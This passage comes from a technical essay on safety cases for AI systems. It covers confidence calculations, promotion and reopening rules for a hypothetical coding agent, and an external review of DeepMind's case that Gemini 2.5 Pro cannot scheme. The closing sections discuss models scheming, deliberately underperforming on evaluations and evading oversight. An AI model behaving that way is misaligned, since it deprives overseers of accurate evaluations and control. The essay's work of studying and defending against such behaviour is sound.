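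The change makes little difference to the cyberattack example. Bloomfield and Rushby treat its three sub-claims as a chain, since the developer can't respond to an attack it hasn't detected. This gives 22%, before allowing for the side-warrant that joins them. The product rule gave the same figure, but the dependence between the sub-claims now provides a reason for it.

The average is the easiest formula to misuse. It works when each sub-claim covers some of the situations that might arise and the question is whether the system will cope with whichever one does. It doesn't work for agent X's four causes of data loss, because all four limits have to hold. Averaging ten required sub-claims at 95% each would give 95%, which is the top of the possible range.

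Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of diverse evidence also has a problem. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, an automated inspection of the program's text, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are diverse, and arrive at 89.5%. This is lower than the figure from testing alone, so adding evidence appears to reduce confidence. The calculation leaves out the case where the methods are not diverse, in which testing still gives 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

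### Where confidence belongs in the argument

A company can record why it is confident without using numbers. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) provides "assurance claim points", which are small solid squares with labels. An author can place one on an arrow, or on an element such as a solution, a context or an assumption. The label identifies a separate argument for having confidence at that point.

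For agent X, a square on the arrow between G1 and G2 would lead to the argument that test behaviour predicts live behaviour. A square on Sn1 would lead to the reasons for trusting the results report, including the check with planted losses. Another on C1 could lead to evidence that access list L matches the agent's actual permissions. The main diagram stays short, and a reviewer who doubts one step knows where to look. However, a square looks the same whether the argument behind it is good or poor. Reviewers may also read only the main diagram, although most of the doubt about agent X lies in what the squares refer to.

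In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby keep side-warrants inside the main argument and assign probabilities only after people have judged the argument to be sound. Its steps must be deductive, its evidence must be weighty enough, and its authors must have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This is sensible because calculating probabilities can't reveal a bad inference, such as inferring live behaviour from test behaviour when the agent can recognise a test.

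Even for a sound argument, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute value they calculate. They use the calculation to compare versions of an argument, to find where more evidence would help most, and to decide how far to reduce effort on less critical systems. When a decision depends on a failure rate, they prefer to state the rate in the claim itself, as agent X's claim does, and to support it with evidence about rates.

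If developers followed the rule strictly, few frontier AI safety cases would reach the calculation. The cyber inability template has eight unresolved defeaters. To do the calculation, Barrett and colleagues had to assume that one of them, the possibility that monitoring misses attacks for weeks, would leave only a minor doubt.

### Asking a panel of language models

Someone still has to estimate the numbers, and one way to do this is a Delphi exercise, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or futurist. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10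 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

The panel first answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions all dated from after the model's training data ended, and all had known answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Its estimates were also less extreme. The copies tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

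The panel could be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. If 40% of the events in a set occur, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will occur. Success on news questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging safety arguments, which usually have no known answer to check against.

The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having a disincentive to shut a system down and 73% for attackers' own data making the evaluation unreliable. The panel put the eighth, that a model would scheme and get around further training, at 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

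Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as a strength, and it does make the procedure repeatable. But 50 copies of one model share its training and therefore its mistakes, so they will agree on a wrong answer as readily as on a right one. The narrow band of results might mean that the panel answers "probably" to any plausible objection. Giving the panel defeaters that experts know to be false would test this. Present-day models would presumably do better than GPT-4o-mini, but they would need the same check.

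#### Deciding which defeater to investigate first

The same study proposes an order for investigating defeaters. A team first deals with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then with any that would force major changes to the argument or the system. It ranks the rest by the score

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater holds, impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted the defeater, and effort is the relative amount of work needed to find out whether it holds. Each is a number from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. In the worked example, all weights equal 1. The defeater about slow detection of attacks has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. The defeater about whether executives would follow the shutdown plan under pressure has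 a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, so it scores 0.85.

Because the formula adds probability to impact, a defeater that hardly matters can rank first. Suppose a possible rounding error in agent X's report has a probability of 0.9, an impact of 0.001 and an effort of 0.5. It scores 1.80, while a possible fault in the backups, with a probability of 0.3, an impact of 0.4 and the same effort, scores 1.40. Barrett and colleagues notice that impact is much smaller than probability in their example, and advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Multiplying probability by impact would do more to fix the problem, because the backup fault would then score over 100 times higher than the rounding error.

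### The dispute over numerical confidence

Of the 19 safety practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) made the most detailed case against these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They studied twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each claim depends on others, and most of the rest used theories that distinguish disbelief from uncertainty. They made small changes to examples that each technique's inventors had published, looked for absurd results, and found them for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit the exercise.

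Under one technique, the top claim of an argument that a system's designers had dealt with 21 hazards scored 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all the evidence was good. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the favourable evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence. The score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the technique, because the favourable evidence about the other hazards masked the change. When they next relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079.

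Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. When Graydon and Holloway cut that 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. A third technique rated a log of hazards partly by whether there was information on the competence of the staff, so the log could have received a high rating even if that information showed the staff were incompetent.

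The inventors had little evidence that their methods worked. One team compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set and test the formulas. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey recorded only their expectations and did not measure accuracy.

Graydon and Holloway also anticipated several objections. It would take studies of typical users and typical arguments to show that a technique works well in general and fails only in unusual cases, though that may be true. Graydon and Holloway reused the inventors' own weights wherever they could, in case anyone objected that the weights in the counterexamples were unrealistic. To the objection that people have to assess confidence somehow, they answer that a number of unknown quality may be worse than a verbal judgement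 of unknown quality, because readers will trust the number more.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a different defence. They suspect that the techniques failed because they were used both to measure confidence and to check that the argument was sound. Under their rule, the unfavourable evidence about one of the 21 hazards would be a defeater, and the designers would have to deal with it before anyone calculated anything. They say that their 2025 method isn't susceptible to the counterexamples.

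This defence works for the procedure as a whole, but the averaging formula can still give a high figure when confidence about one hazard is very low. Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards of equal weight, with 95% confidence about 19 of them and 5% about the last. The formula gives 90.5%. Only the earlier check for soundness would stop someone from accepting that figure, and reviewers under pressure to approve a product may do that check badly. Anyone who reports the average should therefore always report the lowest individual confidence with it.

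Words can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. As a contrasting example, they cite the 1986 Challenger disaster, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, classify claims as true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. A claim counts as true or false only if strong knowledge shows it to be so, and otherwise it is uncertain. Strong knowledge requires evidence that points clearly in one direction, has an uncontroversial interpretation, comes from a trusted source and results from a sound method. If a side-warrant is false or uncertain, the claim above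 it becomes uncertain, however good the other evidence is.

One example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs of structures. The top claim is that the program does as well as an expert inspecting the structure in person. It matches experts who are looking at the same photographs, but experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs. Nobody has settled that doubt, so the top claim is uncertain.

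This is more honest than an invented percentage, and it prevents good evidence from hiding bad evidence. But it treats trivial and devastating doubts alike, so it doesn't help a team with 30 uncertain claims choose where to start. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left, so the team has to resolve every doubt anyway. That seems unrealistic for frontier AI, and they have not yet tested the method on real cases. As a middle course, reviewers can grade their confidence in words, as the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did.

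The critics seem to be right to object to a single confidence figure for a whole safety case. "We are 87% confident that agent X is safe" would hide the choice of formula, the guesses behind the inputs and the weakest part of the argument. Their objections are much weaker for numbers that count something, such as losses in 30,000 tasks or altered copies that a team failed to recognise. Rough estimates are also useful for exploring an argument. If the company halves its confidence in the scoring program and the conclusion about agent X barely changes, either the program doesn't matter to the conclusion or the argument contains a mistake.

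Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar answers from the same technique, whether those answers survive unimportant changes to the argument, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The last check is difficult for nuclear plants and aircraft, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. It might be easier for coding agents. A company with several hundred deployments could record its confidence in each claim beforehand, then count how many of its 90%-confidence claims turned out to be true.

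## Promotion criteria: when a claim is accepted and when it is reopened

However the company measures its confidence in agent X, someone has to decide whether people may rely on the top claim. The company should write both its falsifiers and the rule for that decision before the results arrive.

### What the standards leave open

The main standards for safety arguments contain no such rule. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) leaves the decision to the people who approve an argument. In its summary of version 3, SCSC stresses the need for a review and challenge process. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on assurance, lists what an assurance case must contain but sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, sets no pass mark for safety.

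This is understandable, because the same notation has to work for both a reactor and an insulin pump. But it means a diagram can look finished when nobody has agreed to anything in it. If a GSN goal has neither a hollow diamond (undeveloped) nor a cross (defeated), three experts may have approved it, or nobody may have read it.

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), from the software standards consortium Object Management Group (OMG), is a data format that lets different tools exchange safety arguments. It has a longer list of labels, giving every claim one of six states.

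| SACM state | Meaning | Nearest GSN equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The author states the claim and is expected to support it (the default) | Goal with no mark |
| Needs support | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence | Undeveloped goal |
| Assumed | The author deliberately offers no support | Assumption |
| Axiomatic | The author declares the claim true and in no need of argument | None |
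| Defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim | Cross |
| As cited | The claim takes its state from a claim elsewhere that it cites | Away goal, which repeats a goal from another module |

None of the six means "accepted". Most record what the author intends, and "axiomatic" lets an author end an argument without anyone else's approval. A hurried author could apply it to "The tasks in suite T are representative of the tasks in deployment Y", which is probably the most doubtful statement in the case.

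OMG released a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026, but version 2.3, from October 2023, is still the formal standard. Draft text for 2.4 lets several assessors record separate judgements of the same case, and state whether they used opinion, logic or a written rule to decide that a claim was defeated. This would provide a place to record a promotion rule. However, the draft treats a claim as undefeated by default, which is the wrong default for a safety case because the developer has the burden of proof. Later assessments also override earlier ones, so a company could override a critical review by commissioning a friendly one afterwards.

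### The conditions in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions for accepting a case cover its reasoning, evidence, defeaters and residual doubts, in that order.

Software can check the argument's structure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the argument must be connected and lead to a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence, a declared assumption, a separately assessed argument or an accepted doubt. An argument made of nonsense could pass this check, so people have to judge whether each step is deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby's tool treats every step as sound until a reviewer attaches a defeater to it, so an unreviewed case looks the same as one that survived review. The company should therefore require a named reviewer for every step in agent X's case.

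Rushby wants evidence to meet a threshold of weight, which may differ from claim to claim, but doesn't propose a figure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts state their confidence in words, which are then converted to numbers, with "neutral" as 0.5, "confident" as 0.9 and "very confident" as 0.99. If a test report moves an expert from neutral to confident, they score the change with a measure from John Maynard Keynes, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new confidence to the old. The result is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm".

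That verdict seems to come more from the measure than from the evidence. An expert who starts at neutral can score at most 0.30 on that measure, even by becoming certain, so "confident" and "very confident" score almost the same. On Good's measure, which compares odds, moving from neutral to "confident" scores 0.95 and moving from neutral to "very confident" scores 2.0. A company that wants a numerical threshold should therefore set it on Good's measure.

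Of the ways to deal with a defeater, accepting it as a residual doubt is the easiest to abuse, because the rest of the assessment ignores residual doubts. In return, Bloomfield and Rushby require the developers to justify ignoring them. For each doubt, they combine the likelihood that they are wrong to treat it as residual with the worst possible consequences. They then sort the resulting risks into four classes:

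- Significant: a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, so it can't count as residual and the developers have to eliminate or reduce it.
- Minor: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is small enough in number and severity to stay below the threshold.
- Negligible: doubts of this kind are trivial even when there are many, such as warnings about programming style.

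Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain when the assessment ends.

For agent X, doubts that are each minor may not be manageable as a group. Suppose its scoring program flags 20 test runs as ambiguous, and an engineer checks each one and decides that no data was lost. If the engineer has a 2% chance of being wrong about each run, independently of the others, there is a 33% chance that at least one was a real loss, which would make a reported total of zero losses false. With three ambiguous runs, the chance would be only 6%.

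### Is indefeasibility attainable?

These conditions are meant to produce an indefeasible belief, one that no credible new information would overturn. Bloomfield and Rushby also use this criterion to decide when developers and assessors can stop work.

Rushby gives two forms of the criterion. The ideal form requires that no information exists that would change the verdict, which nobody could verify without knowing everything. The form Rushby calls more realistic requires only that the assessors can't imagine any such information. This can be checked, but the result depends on the assessors' experience. Those who have never seen a coding agent wipe a database would find this form easier to satisfy than those who have.

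*Assurance 2.0* uses a more practical standard, under which a case can contain doubts and still be indefeasible if the developers know about them, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. The case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, as there nearly always are for a learned system.

Rushby's account of how aircraft software earns trust shows what AI developers are missing. The probability that a system gets through n independent demands without failing is

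P(no failure in n demands) = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

where q is the probability that the software has no faults at all, and f is the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand. If a thorough assurance case justifies a q of 0.9, the chance of survival never falls below 90%, whether the fleet makes a thousand flights or a hundred million. Rushby adds that the second term still matters, because a regulator who approves ten types of aircraft on this basis should expect one of them to have faults.

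For agent X, q is practically zero, because nobody can credibly claim that a language model wouldn't lose data on any input. The chance of avoiding a loss therefore depends almost entirely on the second term, which shrinks with every task. Suppose the agent loses data in 1 task in 100,000, a tenth of its limit. Over a month of a million tasks, its chance of losing no data is still only about 0.005%. The company therefore can't accept a claim that the agent will never lose data, but it can accept a claim about the rate of loss, which it has to keep checking.

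Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim to have solved this problem. Their method mainly addresses conventional systems, and they treat AI separately. Rushby suggests gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system is running.

Indefeasibility is more realistic for the ordinary software around an AI system. Rushby notes that engineers can surround a component they don't fully trust with monitors they do trust. The claim that agent X can't delete the customers' backups depends on access controls, which a few competent engineers could examine completely. If they do, the company might reasonably treat that claim as indefeasible and all its claims about the agent's own behaviour as provisional. Protecting backups helps more with destroyed data than with leaks, since a backup can't make published data private again.

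#### What a weaker rule would lose

For safety cases, Rushby wants every defeater to be defeated, however much evidence there is on the other side. He rejects the obvious alternative, which is to weigh the arguments on each side and accept the claim if the supporting ones are clearly stronger. He describes a program called Carneades that can do this by adding up weighted arguments for and against a conclusion. Under such a rule, nine clean test reports could outweigh one report that the scoring program doesn't notice emptied tables, even if all nine relied on that program.

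That prohibition is probably the most valuable part of the criterion, and nobody has to know everything to follow it. The company could keep it in a weaker rule, such as "After search S, no known and unresolved defeater would change the decision, and this verdict lasts until date D." The company would then state how hard it has looked, which "we can't imagine anything" leaves out, without promising anything about what people will discover later.

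The company can also test whether its standard for accepting claims is high enough by counting how often it has to reopen them. If it accepts 40 claims in a year and new information overturns 12 of them within six months, its reviewers are accepting claims too easily.

### More rigour for more serious harm

Applying every condition in full to every claim would be wasteful. Under the guidelines for aircraft software, developers must meet all 71 objectives only at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Rushby reports that they must meet 69 at level B, 62 at C and 26 at D.

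It is less clear which parts of an argument a developer can safely relax. Rushby would ask for less evidence, such as fewer tests, but leave the sub-claims alone, because removing one opens a gap in the reasoning. But the aircraft guidelines also relax the reasoning. At level D, developers don't have to write the detailed requirements that link a program's code to its overall requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this replaces two smaller steps with one large leap and makes the side-warrant harder to justify. The company could follow Rushby more strictly by using the same argument for every customer, but requiring a clean run of 3,000 tasks where agent X works only on dummy data and 300,000 where it can reach medical records.

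For cars, ISO 26262 uses a similar scale. It assigns each hazardous event a level from A to D based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Level D requires the worst rating on all three, and improving any one of them by a single class lowers the level to C. The safety assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. At level D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

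IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and measures failure differently depending on how often a safety function is used. For a function that operates at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the strictest level, SIL 4, requires a probability of failure below 1 in 10,000 each time. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard counts failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. Agent X's limit is also 1 in 10,000, but calling it "SIL 4" would be wrong because the agent is in frequent use. At a million tasks a month, an agent at that limit would lose data about once every seven hours, more than 10,000 times too often for SIL 1.

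ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines an integrity level more generally, as a claim that includes limits on some property, the conditions under which those limits apply and the tolerable uncertainty. Agent X's top claim includes the limit and the conditions but not the uncertainty, which the company has to settle in its promotion rule. *Assurance 2.0* points out that developers can trade the limit against the uncertainty, for example by claiming a lower integrity level with more confidence. A clean run of 30,000 tasks gives 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000, or 99% confidence in a rate below about 1.5 in 10,000.

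#### Who may accept the remaining risk

The more serious a risk is, the more senior the person who accepts it should be. The US military uses its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, alongside acquisition rules that let a programme manager accept low and medium risks but require more senior officials to accept serious and high ones. Representatives of the people who will use the system must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

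The requirement for users' agreement matters particularly for agent X, because the company earns the revenue while its customers bear any loss of data. A product manager could reasonably accept a doubt about how the logs record time zones. A doubt about whether the agent might copy passwords into public files should go to an executive who can cancel the release and to the customers who own the passwords. Whoever signs should also confirm that the doubt has no easy remedy. If an afternoon's work would remove it, the company should do that work instead of accepting the doubt.

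### A promotion rule for agent X

The company's rule can use four statuses: proposed, supported, accepted and refuted. The main evidence comes from a pilot in which agent X carries out 30,000 real tasks for customers who have agreed to take part. An audit team that doesn't report to the product manager checks every task.

1. Before the pilot, the company fixes the version of the agent, the definition of a loss, the permissions, the customers and the end date of the claim. At this point the claim is proposed.
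2. If the audit team finds no losses in the 30,000 tasks, the claim becomes supported. If it finds eight or more, the claim is refuted. Anything between leaves it proposed.
3. Every required sub-claim and side-warrant must also be supported, and a named reviewer must have approved each step of the reasoning.
4. Any open defeater blocks promotion, whatever the count. A reviewer may dismiss a frivolous one, but must sign the dismissal and give a reason.
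5. Somebody with enough authority accepts the residual doubts in writing, both one by one and as a group.
6. The claim then becomes accepted, with an expiry date and a list of events that will reopen it.

The third condition is needed because a clean pilot can miss whole categories of risk. If no outsider attacked the pilot customers, the 30,000 tasks contain no information about planted instructions, and the company needs separate tests for those. A claim can't have a higher status than the lowest-status support it depends on.

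The thresholds of zero and eight losses have the following effect on agents with different true rates of loss.

| True losses per 10,000 tasks | Supported (0 losses) | Still proposed (1 to 7) | Refuted (8 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 3% | Almost never |
| 0.1 | 74% | 26% | Almost never |
| 0.5 | 22% | 78% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 5% | 94% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | Almost never | 2% | 98% |

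An agent that is twice as good as it needs to be will therefore usually not be promoted, so a company that expects a rate of about 0.5 should plan a larger pilot from the start.

#### Closing the loopholes

The rule must forbid a company that gets two losses from running the pilot again. If the company could repeat the pilot until one run was clean, an agent exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of promotion within ten attempts. *Assurance 2.0* gives a similar example, in which a developer reports that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually do so if the developer ignores failures, so the claim should say that the system completed N demands in succession without failing and that nobody observed any other failures.

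The company can allow a second chance if it decides to do so in advance. For example, it could promote the claim after no losses in 37,000 tasks, or after exactly one loss in those tasks followed by none in the next 13,000. An agent at the limit would still pass only about 5% of the time. The company can't start with the 30,000-task rule and add an extension after seeing a loss.

The company could evade the rule more subtly by making a trivial change, calling the result a new version and restarting the count. It should therefore keep a public list of every pilot, including the failed ones, and restart the count only after an engineer has identified the cause of each loss and shown that the new version fixes it.

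The defeater condition also needs a safeguard. Suppose the audit team finds nine losses, and the developers object that the scoring program wrongly counts renamed tables as deleted. If they are right, the claim is neither refuted nor supported, because the pilot's scores are no longer evidence for or against it. The team has to score the tasks again.

### When to reopen an accepted claim

Every accepted claim about an AI system should have an expiry date. Agent X's claim covers six months, so it should then return to "proposed" unless somebody renews it. If the claim stayed accepted until the company withdrew it, an overworked team could leave it in force for years.

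During the six months, the audit team checks 30,000 randomly chosen live tasks. The company should return the claim to "proposed" if the audit finds two losses, and mark it "refuted" if it finds eight. Two losses would bring the combined total for the pilot and the audit to 2 in 60,000 tasks. The 95% upper limit on the loss rate would then be slightly above 1 in 10,000, so the evidence would no longer support the claim. An agent with twice the permitted loss rate would reach two losses in the audit 98% of the time, while one with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so only about 4% of the time.

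Other events should reopen the claim immediately, whatever the count:

- The supplier changes the model, which puts every test result in doubt.
- The company gives the agent a new tool or permission, which affects the claims about overreach and planted instructions.
- Customers start assigning a new kind of work, so the division into bug fixes, database changes and server configuration no longer covers everything.
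- Somebody publishes a new way to plant instructions, and the company hasn't yet tried it on agent X.
- The agent causes a loss of a kind that the argument treats as impossible, such as deleting a locked backup. One such event is enough, because it shows that the reasoning is wrong.

Some changes should reopen only part of a safety case. OMG's draft of SACM 2.4 includes labels for elements that an assessor considers sound for now but wants to check again later, elements that need revision, and elements that have become obsolete. If the company changes the scoring program, it can mark the test reports for rechecking and leave the claim about backups alone.

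#### Matching evidence to the right version

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a way to prevent people from applying old safety results to new systems. Each result becomes a small, machine-readable record that lists the property, how it was measured, the value and the test conditions. The record also contains a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone checking the hash would then see that a result for version 4.2 of agent X does not match version 4.3.

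This works well for files that the company holds. When it rents a model over the internet, it can't compute a hash of the supplier's model and may not learn about an update. It could ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, and run the same 500 tasks every night to see whether the agent's behaviour shifts. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to reopen the claim, even if the supplier said the model had not changed.

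### Safety performance indicators

The safety performance indicators (SPIs) in UL 4600 can give an earlier warning than a count of losses. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold that tests a particular claim in the safety case. A performance figure, such as the average time agent X takes to fix a bug, isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

| Claim in agent X's case | Indicator | The claim fails if |
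|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the permissions on access list L | Credentials it uses that list L omits | There is one |
| Live tasks resemble the pilot tasks | Share of tasks that change a database | It rises 10 percentage points above the pilot's share |
| The scoring program notices losses | Planted losses it detects, out of 20 a month | It detects fewer than 19 |
| Engineers can restore any deleted file within a day | Time taken in a monthly drill | A drill takes longer than a day |

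All four of these could fail before any customer lost data. A failure would show that the company's stated reason for thinking agent X safe was wrong, though it wouldn't prove that the agent was dangerous. In that respect, an SPI is a falsifier that somebody checks continuously.

A single reading can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A scoring program that detects only 90% of losses would still find at least 19 out of 20 losses in about 39% of months, though it would have less than a 1% chance of doing so six months in a row. If the company checks ten indicators every week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two or three false alarms in six months. If every alarm halted the deployment, the staff would soon raise the thresholds. It is better to recheck a statistical alarm quickly with fresh data, but a forbidden credential should stop the agent at once.

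### Dynamic safety cases

A conventional safety case may need few changes after approval, but a frontier AI system can change every few weeks, and people keep finding new uses for it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated way to keep the argument up to date. It combines safety performance indicators (SPIs) with an earlier method from the self-driving car industry, in which software links parts of the argument to the parts of the system they describe. When something changes, the software can identify the claims that need attention. The paper demonstrates the idea on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities.

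This should help with changes somebody anticipated. If the company has linked the claim about permissions to list L, software can flag the claim as soon as anyone edits the list. It can't respond to a risk nobody has connected to the argument, such as a new kind of attack on a tool everybody considered harmless. People still have to search for new defeaters, and a lack of alerts shouldn't count as evidence that there are none.

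Zhao goes further and automates the decision on whether to deploy a system. Rules combine the records for individual components, and software checks the results against a written policy. In one example, the policy requires a score above 0.95 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. A prototype blocked deployments that broke its policy.

The combining rules need the same scrutiny as any side-warrant. In Zhao's example, two image classifiers vote on each answer. Under attack, one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and Zhao suggests the lower figure as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the pair fails whenever its members disagree, and no attack fools both, the pair is right only 40% of the time. A gate that relied on the 60% figure could approve a system that should have failed. Zhao's records also have no field for open defeaters,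 so a component with an excellent score would pass despite a serious one.

It seems sensible to let software demote claims but not promote them, because customers may lose their data if it wrongly accepts a claim, while the company loses only some time if it wrongly withdraws one. For agent X, a program could return the claim to "proposed" when an indicator fails or the expiry date arrives, and a person would have to restore it.

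Demotion also has to change what the agent is allowed to do. If customers depend on agent X every day, switching it off could itself cause harm, and managers would be reluctant to reopen any claim that might lead to a shutdown. The company should prepare a safer mode in advance, in which the agent can read files and suggest changes but an engineer has to approve each change. The agent would switch to that mode whenever its top claim lost its accepted status.

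## A published safety case under external review

Unlike the safety case for the hypothetical Agent X, Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in early 2025, has had critical outside review. DeepMind published the case in May 2025 to argue that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Six outside reviewers published their assessment in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

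### Google DeepMind's argument

The top claim is that the model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", meaning that its goals conflicted with its developer's. This is an inability argument with two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, in this case as well as the most skilled humans could. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about its own deployment and use them.
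- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If H stands for severe harm, S for enough stealth and A for enough awareness, the argument is

H ⊃ (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

where ∨ means "or". The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises or the wording of the claims.

Google DeepMind supports the need for stealth with an analogy: ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cites expert consensus for the need for awareness. It ran 16 evaluations for the second premise, and the results are in the model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

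| Ability | Evaluations | Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 5 | Low success rates on three; about 44% and 35% on the other two, similar to humans |
| Situational awareness | 11 | No successes in 50 attempts on eight; 42% at most on the other three |

The model matched humans on two of the five stealth tests, so the argument relies mainly on the awareness results. Even when the model failed all 50 attempts at a test, the result shows only that its true success rate is below about 6% at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts are independent. A company might run a model thousands of times a day, so even a 1% success rate could matter.

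### The review team and its steps

The six reviewers each worked on the case for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, but some had never worked on a safety case before. They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as a counterweight to the developer's confirmation bias. They worked in roughly this order:

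1. They studied safety cases, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined the scope and purpose of the case, its use of CAE and its logic.
4. They drew a model of the system that the case was supposed to cover.
5. They brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them.
6. They weighed the evidence, read the literature that the case cited and searched for counterexamples.
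7. They wrote three counter-cases.

The reviewers found the top claim hard to assess because several of its terms were undefined. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold, so the reviewers had to choose their own. They chose a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

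The system was equally unclear. The reviewers modelled it as eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors, and judged that the evaluations tested only one, the language model. A deployed model with memory and access to company documents may have much more information about its situation than the same model has in a short test.

The case was also likely to go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. During that time, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context to make the models more useful, and so would be working to remove the inability on which the case relied.

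### Objections to each claim

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters of every claim, and then criticised each other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already raised. The table summarises the list.

| Claim | Main objections | Had Google DeepMind raised them? |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned | The argument covers only harm through scheming in an internal deployment | No |
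| Severe harm needs both stealth and awareness | One may be enough, and the model's surroundings may supply some of what it lacks | No |
| AI models resemble human employees in the relevant ways | They may work faster, have more opportunities or have other superhuman skills | Yes |
| Ordinary oversight stops humans from causing severe harm | The case assumes this without evidence from practice | No |
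| Oversight of AI will be at least as strong | Reviewers may face too much AI-written code, and companies may want to save money | Yes |
| Severe harm needs basic awareness | People may give the model the information or access it needs; the cited experts don't agree on a minimum level | No |
| The stealth tests reflect real-world stealth | The tests may be too hard or too specific, and they mostly leave out the software around the model | In part |
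| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | It may have underperformed deliberately, and there were few human results to compare it with | Yes |
| Failing the awareness tests shows a lack of awareness | The tests are narrow and the pass mark is arbitrary | In part |
| The model fails the awareness tests | It may have underperformed deliberately, and better supporting software may raise its scores | Yes |

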